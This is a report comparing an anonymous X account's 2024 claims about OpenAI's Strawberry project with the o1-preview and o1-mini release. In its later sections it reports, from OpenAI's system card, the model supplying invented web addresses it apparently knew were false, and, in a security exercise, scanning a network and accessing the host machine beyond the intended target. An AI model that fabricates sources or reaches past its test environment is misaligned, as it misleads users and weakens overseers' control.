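# The iruletheworldmo account's OpenAI leak claims compared with the o1-preview release

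## What was the account, and what was already public when it began posting?

@iruletheworldmo is an anonymous account on X (formerly Twitter). In August 2024 it became briefly famous among people who follow artificial intelligence for posting a stream of predictions about unreleased work at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. It gave dates for new models and hinted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, had arrived or was about to. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first public models from a project known internally as Strawberry. Both are reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through intermediate steps before they answer.

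The account had been posting about strawberries for more than a month by then. Journalists had been writing about Strawberry since July, and about the same project under an older name since the previous November, so a correct claim that repeats their reporting is not evidence that the account had a source inside the company.

### The account

The account's display name was three strawberry emojis, and its profile picture showed Joaquin Phoenix in *Her*, a film about a man who falls in love with an AI. According to TechBriefly, the account became active on 3 August 2024 and had more than 14,000 followers in under a week. The article reproduces a post from 9 August, so the follower figure probably comes from after the exchange with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that made the account well known, and is a poor guide to how many people were reading it before then.

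The account's age is uncertain. ArtSmart, a software vendor's newsletter and not a strong source, reported that the profile gave a joining date of August 2022, but doubted that date. The account could have been created then and sat idle for two years before its burst of posts began around 3 August 2024.

Those posts were grand in tone. *The AI-Obsessed Are Driving Themselves Mad* (Herrman, 2024), a New York magazine column, quoted several: "You're about to taste agi", "the singularity isn't coming. it's here", "Tonight, we evolve." (The singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology starts improving itself beyond human control.) Another post called Q* a portal rather than a project. This was gibberish to most people, but readers who had followed OpenAI in the press would have recognised nearly every noun.

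### What the press had reported by August 2024

The name Q* (pronounced "Q-star") became public in November 2023, the week OpenAI's board fired Altman and then took him back. Two unnamed people told Reuters that several staff researchers had written to the board before the firing to warn of a discovery they thought could threaten humanity (*OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster*, 2023). One of them said that some at OpenAI saw Q* as a possible breakthrough on the way to AGI. The evidence for this was modest. With a great deal of computing power, the new model could solve certain math problems at a grade-school level, which made the researchers hopeful about what would follow.

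Reuters never saw the letter and could not verify what the model could do, but the story still spread. By the morning of 23 November, *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (Hetzner, 2023) had repeated it to Fortune's readers. From then on, anyone who wanted to sound informed about OpenAI's secrets could mention the model's name, which people already associated with AGI and danger.

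The second batch of information arrived in July 2024. OpenAI showed its employees a five-level scale for measuring progress towards AGI at an all-hands meeting on 9 July, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward ‘Human-Level’ Problem Solving* (2024) described the scale two days later. Level one is the conversational chatbot. Level two, "Reasoners", covers systems that, according to Bloomberg, do basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools. Level three, "Agents", covers systems that can spend several days acting on a user's behalf. Level four covers AI that comes up with innovations, and level five, "Organizations", covers AI that can do the work of an organisation.

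An OpenAI spokesperson also told Bloomberg in early July that executives at the meeting had said they believed the company was on level one but "on the cusp" of level two. A person familiar with the discussion added that the leadership had demonstrated a research project, involving the GPT-4 model, that the company thought showed some new skills approaching human reasoning. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) repeated this in Fortune the following day.

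Reuters supplied the fruit. On 12 July its reporters Tong and Paul (2024), in *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’*, disclosed the project's name and added that Strawberry was the former Q*. They relied on an internal document that the agency had seen in May and on several unnamed people. (Some later articles place the leak itself in May; that is when Reuters saw the document, not when it published.) The report contained a good deal of detail:

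- Strawberry used a special form of post-training, the stage in which developers adapt a model after its first training on very large amounts of data.
- One source likened it to the "Self-Taught Reasoner", a Stanford method from 2022 in which a model repeatedly generates its own training data.
- Two people had watched what OpenAI staff described as Q* demonstrations, in which the system answered science and maths questions beyond the reach of the models then on sale.
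- OpenAI wanted the models to plan ahead, browse the web on their own and carry out what it termed "deep research".
- Four people who had heard the company's pitches said that OpenAI was telling outsiders it was close to releasing technology with much stronger reasoning.

Reuters also mentioned the demonstration from the all-hands meeting, the first time the two stories had appeared together, but said it could not determine whether the project shown was Strawberry. Three days later, *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024), a short Axios article, drew on both stories and listed the five levels. A reader could learn from that article alone that OpenAI believed it was close to AI with human-level reasoning, and what the company called that stage.

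By mid-July, the name Strawberry, its link to Q*, the term "level two", the emphasis on maths and science, and the expectation of a release before long were all public, but a release date was not. Reuters said it could not establish how close Strawberry was to public release, and neither Bloomberg nor Reuters gave a product name or a price. Somebody with real access could have filled these gaps. By mid-August at the latest, a test result was also in print. ArtSmart, summarising press reports on Strawberry, repeated a source's statement that OpenAI had internally tested a model that scored over 90% on MATH, a benchmark of advanced maths problems.

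### The photograph, the post and the reply

Expectations of a new reasoning model were already high without any help from the account. On 7 August 2024 Altman posted a picture of strawberries growing in a garden, with the caption "i love summer in the garden". People who followed OpenAI took it as a reference to the code name. VentureBeat covered the excitement the same day and reminded readers of both Reuters reports, but did not mention @iruletheworldmo. It also reported on a new, unnamed chatbot on the LMSYS arena, a public site where users compare models and where OpenAI had tested upcoming releases before. Early users thought the chatbot reasoned better than GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading public model at the time.

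The account posted "altman's strawberry is the key" within minutes of the photograph, according to *The AI Guys Are Driving Themselves Mad*, the online version of Herrman's Intelligencer column. A later post made the account famous: "welcome to level two. how do you feel? did I make you feel?" Altman replied, "amazing tbh".

Altman posted the photograph almost exactly ten hours before he replied to the account. Everyday AI's *GPT-5?*, a mid-August newsletter issue, reproduced both posts with their times, 3:29 p.m. on 7 August for the photograph and 1:26 a.m. on 8 August for the reply. The newsletter does not give a time zone. If it is Coordinated Universal Time, which seems likely, Altman posted the photograph at about 8:30 a.m. in California and replied at about 6:30 that evening. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI could be about to drop Project Strawberry in huge ChatGPT upgrade* incorrectly places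 the photograph last, after the account's post and Altman's reply.

The account's own post is harder to time precisely. Tom's Guide reproduced it with the date, 7 August, but no hour. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI Departures and the “Strawberry” Mystery* puts it "just hours" after the photograph, and DailyAI's *Why is the AI world ranting on about strawberries?* (2024) gives the same order. The sequence was almost certainly photograph, post, reply. The timestamps prove that the reply came after the photograph, but placing the post between them relies on those two articles.

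Tom's Guide gives the events in the wrong order, which makes the account look better informed. In its version, the account announces level two, and Altman replies and then posts about strawberries, as if to confirm it. In fact, Altman first joked publicly about a code name that Reuters had published almost four weeks earlier, and the account, which had strawberries in its name, then picked up the joke.

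### Why the reply persuaded people

Until the reply, the account looked like a sort of meme or satire account, as DailyAI later described it. Afterwards, many people were unsure. Haynes, a search-engine consultant who wrote about being taken in, had thought the posts were crazy talk, "Except that Sam Altman joined in". It seemed irresponsible to her for the head of OpenAI to encourage the account if it were a troll. She was soon refreshing her feed every few minutes and running the account's strawberry pictures through a tool that looks for hidden messages.

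The inference had some basis. Altman had replied unprompted, he was well placed to know whether OpenAI had reached level two, and his two words could be read as a direct answer to "how do you feel?" Everyday AI drew a similar conclusion from his taking part: "this is more than rumors". The timing helped too. As Marketing AI Institute noted, three senior people, including the co-founders Greg Brockman and John Schulman, had just announced departures or leave, and observers were looking for an explanation. Some decided that the account belonged to an insider whose job was to tease a launch. Others thought it was an unreleased OpenAI model, and users of the prediction site Manifold bet on that theory in a market that resolved to "No" on 13 August.

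But the reply could equally have been a joke. Altman may have been enjoying the reaction to his strawberry picture that day and answered a strawberry account in the same spirit, without knowing who ran it. Business Insider's *The Sam Altman stans are having a meltdown. This sounds familiar* (2024) compared the affair to pop fandom, in which a little attention from the star is enough to keep fans believing. The later discussion of inside knowledge covers whether the reply shows any real connection to OpenAI.

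By the end of August, press coverage had become dismissive of the account. Business Insider wrote that its suggestion of being an insider had proved "totally untrue", and Intelligencer wrote that it "didn't know anything". Both were reacting largely to predicted release dates that had passed. Neither could compare the account's other claims with o1-preview and o1-mini, which would not be released for another two weeks. Their verdict may well be right, but it needs to be checked claim by claim.

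### How the scoring works

Each claim gets one of four verdicts. A post from an invented account about an invented company will illustrate them: "Larkfield will release a video model on 10 March."

- A hit is a claim specific enough to fail that came true as stated. Larkfield releases a video model on 10 March.
- A partial hit has one correct element and one wrong element, and the verdict names both. On 10 March Larkfield releases a music model instead: the date was right and the product wrong.
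- A miss is a claim specific enough to fail that did not come true as stated. Larkfield releases nothing at all that spring.
- An unfalsifiable claim is so vague, or concerns matters so hidden, that no public event could show it to be wrong. For this the account would have to write something else, such as "the thing in Larkfield's basement woke up last night".

The words "as stated" are meant to prevent a common kind of cheating, in which a reader returns to a vague sentence after an event and reads the event into it. The post about Q* being a portal is unfalsifiable on any reading. "Welcome to level two" is harder to judge because level two has a published definition, so the verdict depends partly on whether o1 met it. A hit shows only that the account was right, not how it came to be right.

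### What survives of the posts

The surviving record of the posts is patchy and uneven in quality. The best evidence is an embed, a copy of a post that a website displays inside an article, usually with the account's name and a date. TechBriefly preserved two embeds, from 8 and 9 August, but neither contains a checkable prediction. In one, the account says goodbye for a while, and in the other it boasts of giving the best clues "when all the cool humans sleep". Quotations in journalism are the next best evidence. Herrman's are reliable in wording but don't include times. Many other posts, including most of those in Haynes's article, exist only as screenshots, which are easy to crop or alter.

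Paraphrase is the weakest form of evidence, and some of the most specific claims survive only as paraphrases. Haynes writes that the account "tweeted that GPT-5 would arrive on August 15". This names a product and a date, but the words are hers. The original may have included a "maybe" or named the model less plainly, and either would change the verdict. Any claim known only from a paraphrase is therefore labeled as such wherever it is scored.

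People were also selective about which posts they saved. Journalists and followers copied the ones that startled or amused them, or that turned out badly wrong, and had little reason to save dull ones. Any count of hits and misses therefore includes only claims that somebody noticed.

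## Which releases did the account date, and what happened on those dates?

The account's claims that are easiest to check all come from about one week in August 2024. It promised something big for Tuesday the 13th, then GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4, for Thursday the 15th. Around the same time, it named one mysterious new model and said who had made another.

### 13 August, 10 a.m.

On 12 August the account posted "tommorow. 10am." and, on the next line, "the hammer will be there." *GPT-4o Large* (Eliaçık, 2024), an article on the technology site Dataconomy, embedded the post, as did TechBriefly (2024), so its wording and date are reliable. TechBriefly also reports that the account urged followers to "mark their calendars" for 10 a.m. Pacific time on 13 August. It gives no date for this call, which may have been an earlier post or a looser description of the same one. The embedded post included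 a picture, but neither article mentions a product in it.

On 13 August, OpenAI published a coding benchmark that mattered to people who build coding models but was not what the account's followers were waiting for. It was a revision of SWE-bench, an existing test that gives an AI system the code of a real software project and a problem to fix, then checks the fix with tests the system cannot see. OpenAI had found that some of the tasks were unfair or close to impossible. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers checked 1,699 of them, and the company released a set of 500 that had passed. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, against 16% of the original.

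The benchmark later became a standard metric in the release of leading models, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The scoring rules do not allow counting it as the hammer in hindsight, and there were other candidates. Google held its Pixel phone event on 13 August, and Elon Musk's company xAI released a new model late that night.

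The account gave a day and an hour but did not say what would happen, or that OpenAI would be the one to do it. Even sympathetic readers disagreed about what to expect. Beforehand, TechBriefly wondered whether OpenAI would announce a model or the account would introduce itself as Project Strawberry. No major OpenAI launch came at 10 a.m., so the post was wrong if read as a promise of one. But its wording was too vague to show that the prediction had either succeeded or failed.

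### "GPT-4o Large"

Also on 12 August, ChatGPT's official X account announced that a new GPT-4o model had been "out in ChatGPT since last week". Eliaçık treated this as vindicating the iruletheworldmo account, which had spoken of a model named GPT-4o Large, and the line under his headline read "Strawberry told us". In an update after 13 August, he added that OpenAI had unveiled ChatGPT-4o Latest, "previously known as GPT-4o Large". TechBriefly reported much the same. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just got a surprise update* (2024) made a milder connection, suggesting that Altman's strawberry photograph might have been a secret message after all.

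The account deserves credit only if it used the name before OpenAI's announcement, and neither Eliaçık nor TechBriefly shows that it did. Both attribute the name to the account, but neither embeds a post containing it. The 12 August posts they reproduce are the one about the hammer and another that reads, in full, "thanks buddy." Eliaçık writes that the account had named the model "and we are expecting it", which suggests that the name was circulating before the confirmation. But this evidence is weak, because his article is dated the same day as OpenAI's announcement and he revised it afterwards.

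Even an earlier post would not have predicted much, because the model had been running in ChatGPT since the previous week. The account may only have been naming something that people were already using, and some of them had noticed the change. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI confirms that yes, ChatGPT really did get a secret upgrade* ran under a headline that began "I called it!" and mentioned a popular anonymous chatbot on the LMSYS arena that many people by then suspected was the update.

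The name also appears to have been wrong. The model went by chatgpt-4o-latest, and neither Eliaçık nor TechBriefly cites any OpenAI statement that it was ever called "Large". In a post that Digital Trends (2024) quoted, OpenAI described the model as "an improvement to GPT-4o and not a new frontier model" (one at the leading edge of what AI can do). Sources at the company told VentureBeat that the update was a response to user feedback.

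Eliaçık is not a strong source on technical details. He describes GPT-4o Large as a "streamlined variant" that needs less computing power, which doesn't fit the name "Large". He also tells readers they can download its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, although OpenAI did not offer GPT-4o's weights to the public.

AI News reported in *Grok 2! and ChatGPT-4o-latest confuses everybody* (2024) that the update took first place on the LMSYS arena from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, so people who felt that ChatGPT had improved were probably right. The claim about GPT-4o Large was at most partly right, because there was a new version of GPT-4o but it had a different name. Only paraphrases of the claim survive, and if the account first used the name after OpenAI's announcement, the claim was not a prediction.

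### The model called sus-column-r

In early August, one of the most discussed unannounced models on the LMSYS arena was code-named "sus-column-r". I Like Kill Nerds (2024), a technology blog, reported on 14 August that the account had described it as a tiny OpenAI model. The blog does not quote the post or give its date.

Late on 13 August, xAI announced Grok-2 and disclosed that it had been testing an early version on the arena as sus-column-r (*Grok-2 Beta Release*, 2024). The arena's operators published the results the next day, in a post that Maginative (2024) reproduced. After more than 12,000 votes, the model ranked third overall, level with GPT-4o.

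This is the clearest miss in the record. The account named the wrong company as the model's maker, although its original post may have included a "probably" that the blog left out. According to AI News, many people had wrongly thought the model came from Cohere, another AI developer. The mistake is more awkward for an account that hinted at access to OpenAI, because someone who knew which models OpenAI was testing should have known that this was not one of them.

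That same week, ArtSmart wrote that the account had been getting OpenAI releases right "with a suspiciously high degree of accuracy", but it gave no examples. Later in the same issue, it reported that sus-column-r was Grok-2, apparently overlooking that this counted against the account.

### GPT-5: ready, not next, then due on Thursday

The account's claims about GPT-5 changed within days. I Like Kill Nerds is the best source for them because it was written on 14 August, before anyone could know how they would turn out. The account first said GPT-5 was ready and its release depended on safety and on what Google did next. It then said the coming release would not quite be GPT-5. Finally, it said GPT-5 would arrive on Thursday, 15 August.

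The blog quotes only one of these posts, "tomorrow, everything changes", which would be too vague to score on its own. But the blogger understood the account to mean GPT-5 and called the prediction "about as specific as it gets". Haynes, who had been following the account closely, independently reports the same product and date. This paraphrase is much better supported than most because it comes from two people, one of whom wrote before the predicted date.

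The claim that GPT-5 was ready but held back can't be disproved, since a company can finish a model without announcing it. But OpenAI's public statements suggested otherwise. Neowin's *OpenAI's new chatgpt-4o-latest model re-claims the No.1 position in LMSYS Chatbot Arena* noted that the company had begun training its next big frontier model earlier that year and had recently ruled out revealing it at its 2024 developer events. A surprise in August was still possible, but these statements gave no reason to expect one.

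The account correctly claimed that the next release would not be GPT-5, though the claim survives only as paraphrase. OpenAI's next major release was o1-preview on 12 September. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, and *Here's everything in GPT-5 that's new and different* (Sternlicht, 2025) reported its launch that day.

The 15 August date was wrong by 357 days. The AI News (2024) daily digest for 14 and 15 August, which drew on 384 X accounts, seven Reddit forums and 29 Discord servers, found "no major story" and called it a quiet day. Business Insider later wrote that the account had predicted a release date for Strawberry, but did not say which date. This may have been the same prediction under another name, so this report does not score it separately.

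The correct prediction deserves very little credit, because the account had claimed both that GPT-5 would come next and that it would not. One of those claims had to be true, so the account didn't need to know anything about OpenAI's plans to get one right. Followers who quote the correct post and forget the other make the account look better informed than the two posts together show.

The account gets no credit for foresight under either fair way of scoring these claims. A scorer can count both, which gives one hit and one miss, or count only the forecast that stood when the date arrived, which gives one miss.

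I Like Kill Nerds noted the account's contradictions and suggested that they might be sloppiness, or that the account might be contradicting itself on purpose to look incompetent and confuse people. A believer who accepts the second explanation can treat every wrong prediction as further evidence that an insider runs the account.

### How followers rescued 15 August

Haynes's account of the day shows how quickly a failed prediction could be reinterpreted as possibly correct. She notes that GPT-5 did not arrive, imagines the obvious response ("See, he's a fraud!"), and then writes, "Or wait. Perhaps it did."

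On the evening of 15 August, a group of AI enthusiasts were talking in an X Space, a live audio discussion that anyone on the site can listen to. Many had come to talk about the expected release. A speaker few of them knew joined in, sounding slightly stilted and answering quickly on a wide range of subjects, and some listeners began to suspect that the speaker was a machine. One of them posted that the group had talked to an AI that "might have been ChatGPT5", and Everyday AI reproduced the post the following day. Intelligencer quoted a Reddit user who wrote, "I think I just saw a live demo with GPT 5".

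The listeners tried to test whether the speaker was a chatbot by asking for three effective ways to reduce a carbon footprint, and whether it was ethical for an AI to decide who gets a job based on their social media activity. The speaker played along, joking about being "the most sophisticated chatbot" and about having algorithms that were not yet refined enough. This was a poor test because a person can easily answer both questions, and can also pretend to be software as a joke.

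People then looked for supporting evidence. They found suspicious patterns in the speaker's voice and a hidden clue in the display name. They also pointed to a research paper on "personhood credentials", a proposed way for internet users to prove that they are human without revealing who they are. OpenAI researchers were among its authors, and it appeared at almost the same time as the discussion. Everyday AI found the timing weird, and others wondered whether the speaker was part of the study. But the paper's authors came from several companies and universities, and a paper like that takes months to prepare, so its timing is weak evidence of anything about a conversation on X.

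The theory had some basis, because OpenAI had already shown a voice mode that could hold a spoken conversation in real time, although most users did not have it yet. Everyday AI said the voice "did kinda sound AI-y", but conceded that the speaker could be a human trying to sound like an AI and doubted that OpenAI would release GPT-5 any time soon. The account itself encouraged the speculation, according to Haynes and Intelligencer.

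The speaker was human and later posted a video to end the rumour. Doubt about the speaker's identity would not have supported the prediction, because the account had said that GPT-5 would arrive, and an unannounced voice in an audio chat is not a release in any ordinary sense. If it were, a believer could claim that any unfamiliar account on X was the new model, and no predicted release date could be proved wrong.

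### The retraction and the ban

Haynes first wrote that she believed the speaker was "GPT-5 in action". On 17 August she added a note at the top of her article saying that the strawberry account and the promotion of the speaker as GPT-5 appeared to have been "a grift". She wrote, "They got me". She considered deleting the article but left it up as a warning.

Her retraction was only partial. She had stopped trusting the account but had not concluded that it was simply making things up. Beside her original statement about GPT-5, she wrote only that she was no longer sure, and she still listed an advanced voice assistant as a possible but unlikely explanation. She also suggested that the affair might have been a publicity stunt for Worldcoin, a project co-founded by Altman that scans people's irises to verify that they are human, or an attempt to discredit the project.

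Other people with larger followings had been drawn in too. Pliny the Liberator, an anonymous account known for getting AI models to break their own rules, was briefly convinced that the speaker might be an AI. Intelligencer reports that he later held a debriefing with his followers, some of whom were angry that he had led them to believe it, or at least let them.

The moderators of r/singularity, a large Reddit forum for people who expect rapid progress in AI, banned links to the account at least a day before its GPT-5 date. Intelligencer mentions the ban after saying that the account's release dates "came and went", which makes it sound like a response to both failures. However, AI News had already reported the ban in its issue covering 13 and 14 August. That issue does not print the banned username, but it describes posts about the "strawberry" incident and says that the moderators were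 acting against misinformation and trolling.

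## How did o1-preview and o1-mini compare with what the account had described?

OpenAI released its reasoning models on Thursday, 12 September 2024, four weeks after the date the account had given for GPT-5. They were much better than GPT-4o at hard problems in maths, science and programming, but OpenAI expected GPT-4o to remain more capable for many common uses. The account had promised level two, AGI and the singularity, and its GPT-5 prediction had become associated with a price of $1,000 a month.

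### What subscribers got

Subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus and Team plans could use both models immediately, according to OpenAI's *Introducing OpenAI o1-preview* (2024). Enterprise and Edu customers got access the following week. OpenAI also planned to offer o1-mini, the smaller and faster model, to free users, but gave no date.

Subscribers could at first send only 30 messages a week to o1-preview and 50 to o1-mini. On 17 September OpenAI raised the limits to 50 a week for o1-preview and 50 a day for o1-mini. Neither model could browse the web or accept files or images, although Reuters had reported in July that OpenAI wanted Strawberry to browse on its own.

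Developers could use the models through OpenAI's API, which connects them to other software, but only if they qualified for "usage tier 5". They were limited to 20 requests a minute and lacked several standard features, including function calling, which lets a model use external tools. They paid by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. FindAIList, a directory of AI products, lists o1-mini at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. OpenAI said o1-mini was 80% cheaper than o1-preview, which implies $15 and $60 for the larger model. The directory is not a strong source, so these prices are less certain than the message limits.

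The lack of web access sometimes led to made-up sources. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), which describes the company's safety tests, includes a conversation about brownie recipes in which the user asks for more references. The model's reasoning includes a statement that it cannot retrieve real web addresses, but the model supplies a list of plausible ones. An automated monitor flagged about 0.4% of roughly 100,000 test responses as containing false information that the model appeared to have identified as false. Most of these responses were to requests for sources that the model could not look up.

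### How OpenAI trained the models

After the o1 models' initial training, OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to train them to write out their intermediate steps at length, called a chain of thought, and to use those steps well. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever tends to earn a reward.

According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the model learned in this way to break difficult steps into simpler ones, to notice and correct its mistakes, and to try a different approach when the first was not working. Its results improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking about each question. The extra thinking made it slow. In a demonstration for The Verge, it took 30 seconds to solve a puzzle about the ages of a prince and a princess.

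OpenAI did not publish the algorithm or explain what it rewarded. Its research lead, Jerry Tworek, said only that the algorithm was "completely new" and that the company had built a dataset for it, as Tangermann reported in *OpenAI Just Released Its Long-Awaited “Strawberry” Model*. ChatGPT users could read only a model-generated summary of the chain of thought. OpenAI said it wanted to be able to monitor the model's unaltered reasoning without showing it to users, and also acknowledged a competitive motive.

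### The scores, and the jump from 13% to 83%

OpenAI published scores for o1-preview, o1-mini and the still unreleased full version of o1. The table shows scores on three tests. AIME is a 15-question math exam for top US high-school students. Codeforces is a competitive programming site that rates players as chess federations do, with higher numbers for stronger players. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult biology, chemistry and physics questions.

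| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1-mini | o1 (unreleased) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt per question | 9.3% | 44.6% | 70.0% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 13.4% | 56.7% | not given | 83.3% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,650 | 1,673 |
| GPQA Diamond, one attempt per question | 50.6% | 73.3% | 60.0% | 77.3% |

These are 2024 results that newer models have long since surpassed: Epoch AI's *o1-preview* page ranks the model 151st of 247.

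The most widely quoted result was a rise from 13% to 83% on AIME, a qualifying exam for the International Mathematics Olympiad. The 83% was the score of o1, which had not yet been released. OpenAI's launch post said it was describing "the next model update", but two sentences later it credited the 83% to "the reasoning model", which readers could easily take to mean the model that had been released.

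The scoring method also made the result look better. To get 83%, OpenAI had o1 answer every question 64 times and counted the most common answer. A subscriber repeating this with o1-preview would have needed 960 messages for the 15 questions, or 32 weeks at the launch limit. With one attempt per question, which is how most people use a chatbot, o1-preview still did far better than GPT-4o, scoring about 45% compared with about 9%.

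o1-mini complicates the picture, because it scored 70% with one attempt and subscribers could use it from the first day. OpenAI's *OpenAI o1-mini* (2024) explains that the company had concentrated the smaller model's early training on science, technology and maths. It paid for this in general knowledge. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o1-mini answered 7% correctly, against 38% for GPT-4o and 42% for o1-preview. People could therefore use a model that came close to o1 in competition maths, but it was a specialist.

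The press made a similar mistake with OpenAI's statement that its model performed like PhD students on hard science questions. Tangermann applied the statement to o1-preview, but OpenAI was again describing the next update. This error matters less because the two models scored only four points apart on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI also warned that beating PhD-level experts on this test did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects".

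### OpenAI tries to calm people down

In August, some OpenAI employees had posted messages asking people to calm down, according to Intelligencer. At the launch, Altman called o1 "still flawed, still limited" and said it seemed more impressive on first use than after more time with it. Tworek told The Verge that the model made up fewer facts but that "we can't say we solved hallucinations".

OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the team "just chose a random word" for the name "Strawberry", in a post that Willison (2024) quoted the day after the launch. Many people had assumed that the name referred to a popular joke about chatbots failing to count the letter r in the word, and some of the account's followers had spent August looking for meaning in pictures of strawberries.

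Altman again played down o1 at a T-Mobile event on 18 September. Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024) summed up the company's message as "lower your expectations", at least for the short term. But Altman also compared o1 to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, and told the audience to expect progress like that from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

### "Welcome to level two"

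The account's post of 7 August could mean that OpenAI had reached level two or that it was about to. Both readings depend on whether o1 belongs at that level. The launch posts did not mention the five-level scale, but Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the T-Mobile event that o1's reasoning was taking the company from level one to the beginning of level two.

He was firmer in early October at DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference, where he said that the company "clearly got to level two with O1". The quotation comes from a machine transcript of a video, *OpenAI: ‘We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning’* (2024), which includes a recording of his answer. The video's presenter, who had created his own reasoning test, thought the claim was bold but not outrageous, and conceded that much of the supporting evidence was anecdotal. o1-preview scored only 7.7% on a new scientific programming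 benchmark, though the presenter considered that test too hard to be a fair measure of level two.

OpenAI wrote the scale and rated its own model on it, so the classification is not independent. It is still the right one to use here because the account borrowed OpenAI's term.

If the post meant that level two had arrived publicly, it was wrong, because OpenAI released no such system on 7 August and o1-preview came out 36 days later. The account may have meant a model inside the company. The system card partly supports that reading, since outside safety testers had access to versions of the o1 models from early August. But the card gives no exact day and does not show when OpenAI first considered the model to be at level two, so the post cannot be disproved as a claim about an internal milestone.

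If the post meant that level two was near, it was correct. Tom's Guide read it that way, writing that the account was suggesting "we're on the cusp" of a breakthrough. OpenAI's executives had used the same phrase in July, so the prediction added nothing to what the press had already reported.

The first reading fits the words better. People say "welcome to" a place when someone has arrived, and the post contains no "soon" or "almost". If the post can have only one verdict, it should be a miss.

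### The $1,000 subscription

The blog I Like Kill Nerds mentioned a price of $1,000 a month for GPT-5's "initial rollout period" and thought it too high. The account was probably the source, because the price comes up in a discussion of its claims, but the blog doesn't explicitly attribute the price to it. The blog also doesn't quote a post, so the claim survives only as a loose paraphrase.

The account's claim was wrong. OpenAI made GPT‑5 available to all users at launch, according to its *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025). Paying customers could use it more, and Pro subscribers got a version that reasoned for longer.

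The predicted price does not fit Strawberry either. Plus cost $20 a month, and OpenAI added o1-preview without charging subscribers extra. Plus and Team subscribers also got the full o1 when it replaced o1-preview in December 2024 (TechYes, 2024). At the same time, OpenAI introduced the Pro plan, which was more expensive but still only a fifth of the predicted price. According to TweakTown's *ChatGPT creator OpenAI announces $200 per month package*, Pro cost $200 a month and included unlimited use of o1. Pro subscribers also got a version of o1 that used more computing power on the hardest problems.

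Before the launch, however, The Information reported that OpenAI was considering subscriptions of up to $2,000 a month for its next models, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI could skyrocket ChatGPT subscription to $2000 per month*. That report makes it more believable that somebody at OpenAI had discussed a price like $1,000. But the account's claim, as the blog relays it, was about what customers would pay, and they never paid that price.

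### AGI, evolution and the singularity

The post "You're about to taste agi" made the testable claim that people would soon be able to use AGI. Tangermann reported that when someone asked Altman at the launch whether o1 amounted to AGI, he answered "No". At DevDay he placed o1 at level two but said it did not feel "AGI-like in a few important ways". In January 2025 Altman dismissed another round of viral posts about OpenAI having secretly achieved AGI, according to Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*.

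Altman was not a neutral judge, because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft covered only technology that fell short of AGI, which gave the label commercial consequences. But outside evidence supported his assessment. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, tried o1-preview and o1-mini on tasks involving autonomous work and AI research. The models did not outperform the best public model METR had already evaluated, although METR could not rule out that they were capable of more than its tests had shown. Business Insider's *OpenAI's o1 model is a new paradigm* (2024) said that o1 brought OpenAI closer to AGI but warned readers not to get carried away.

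The post's prediction was wrong. A follower could argue that "taste" meant only a first hint of AGI and that o1 provided one. But almost any improved model would have met that standard, so the prediction would be too vague to score.

The post "Tonight, we evolve" gave a time but did not name an event. OpenAI released no reasoning model that night, but the account had not said that it would. The post is unfalsifiable because nobody could specify what would count as failing to evolve.

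The claim "The singularity isn't coming. it's here" is harder to classify, because "singularity" usually means AI improving itself beyond human control, which would have testable consequences. If that had begun, OpenAI's most advanced models should have shown some sign of it. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI looked for such abilities in o1 and rated the risk from self-improvement and other autonomous behaviour as low.

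The system card did describe one episode that sounded more dramatic. OpenAI had asked o1 to break into a program as a security exercise, but the program was not running. The model scanned the network, gained access to the machine hosting the test, and got the information it needed there. This was resourceful and potentially dangerous, and OpenAI called it unexpected, but the model was still completing its assigned task and had not improved itself or escaped anyone's control.

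This evidence counts against a singularity in August 2024 but cannot disprove the claim, because the account did not name a system or say what people should expect to see. The meaning of the word has also shifted since then. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) defines the singularity as the point at which AI surpasses humans, with no mention of self-improvement or loss of control. Altman said in July 2026 that this point had arrived, though an expert disputed one piece of the evidence. His statement came almost two years after the account's post, so even if he is right, it does not show that the singularity was "here" in the summer of 2024.

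## Did the correct claims require inside knowledge?

The correct claims almost certainly did not require inside knowledge. The account's main correct claim was that OpenAI would soon release something important called Strawberry, and Reuters had reported nearly all of that in July. The account's claims that went beyond press reports were usually wrong or too vague to check. Reporters with real sources, however, described the product quite accurately before OpenAI launched it.

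### What would count as evidence

A correct claim is evidence of inside access only if an outsider would have been unlikely to make it. The claim must therefore have been specific, the account must have made it in advance, and the information must not already have been public.

Suppose that in August 2024, nine in ten insiders and nine in ten well-read outsiders would have said that Strawberry was coming soon. Making that claim would then be no evidence that someone was an insider. A post naming the release date, 12 September, would have been some evidence, because an employee working on the launch might have known the date, while someone picking a day at random from the next hundred would have had a 1% chance of being right. Even then, thousands of people on X were guessing about OpenAI's plans, and a few were likely to pick the right day by luck.

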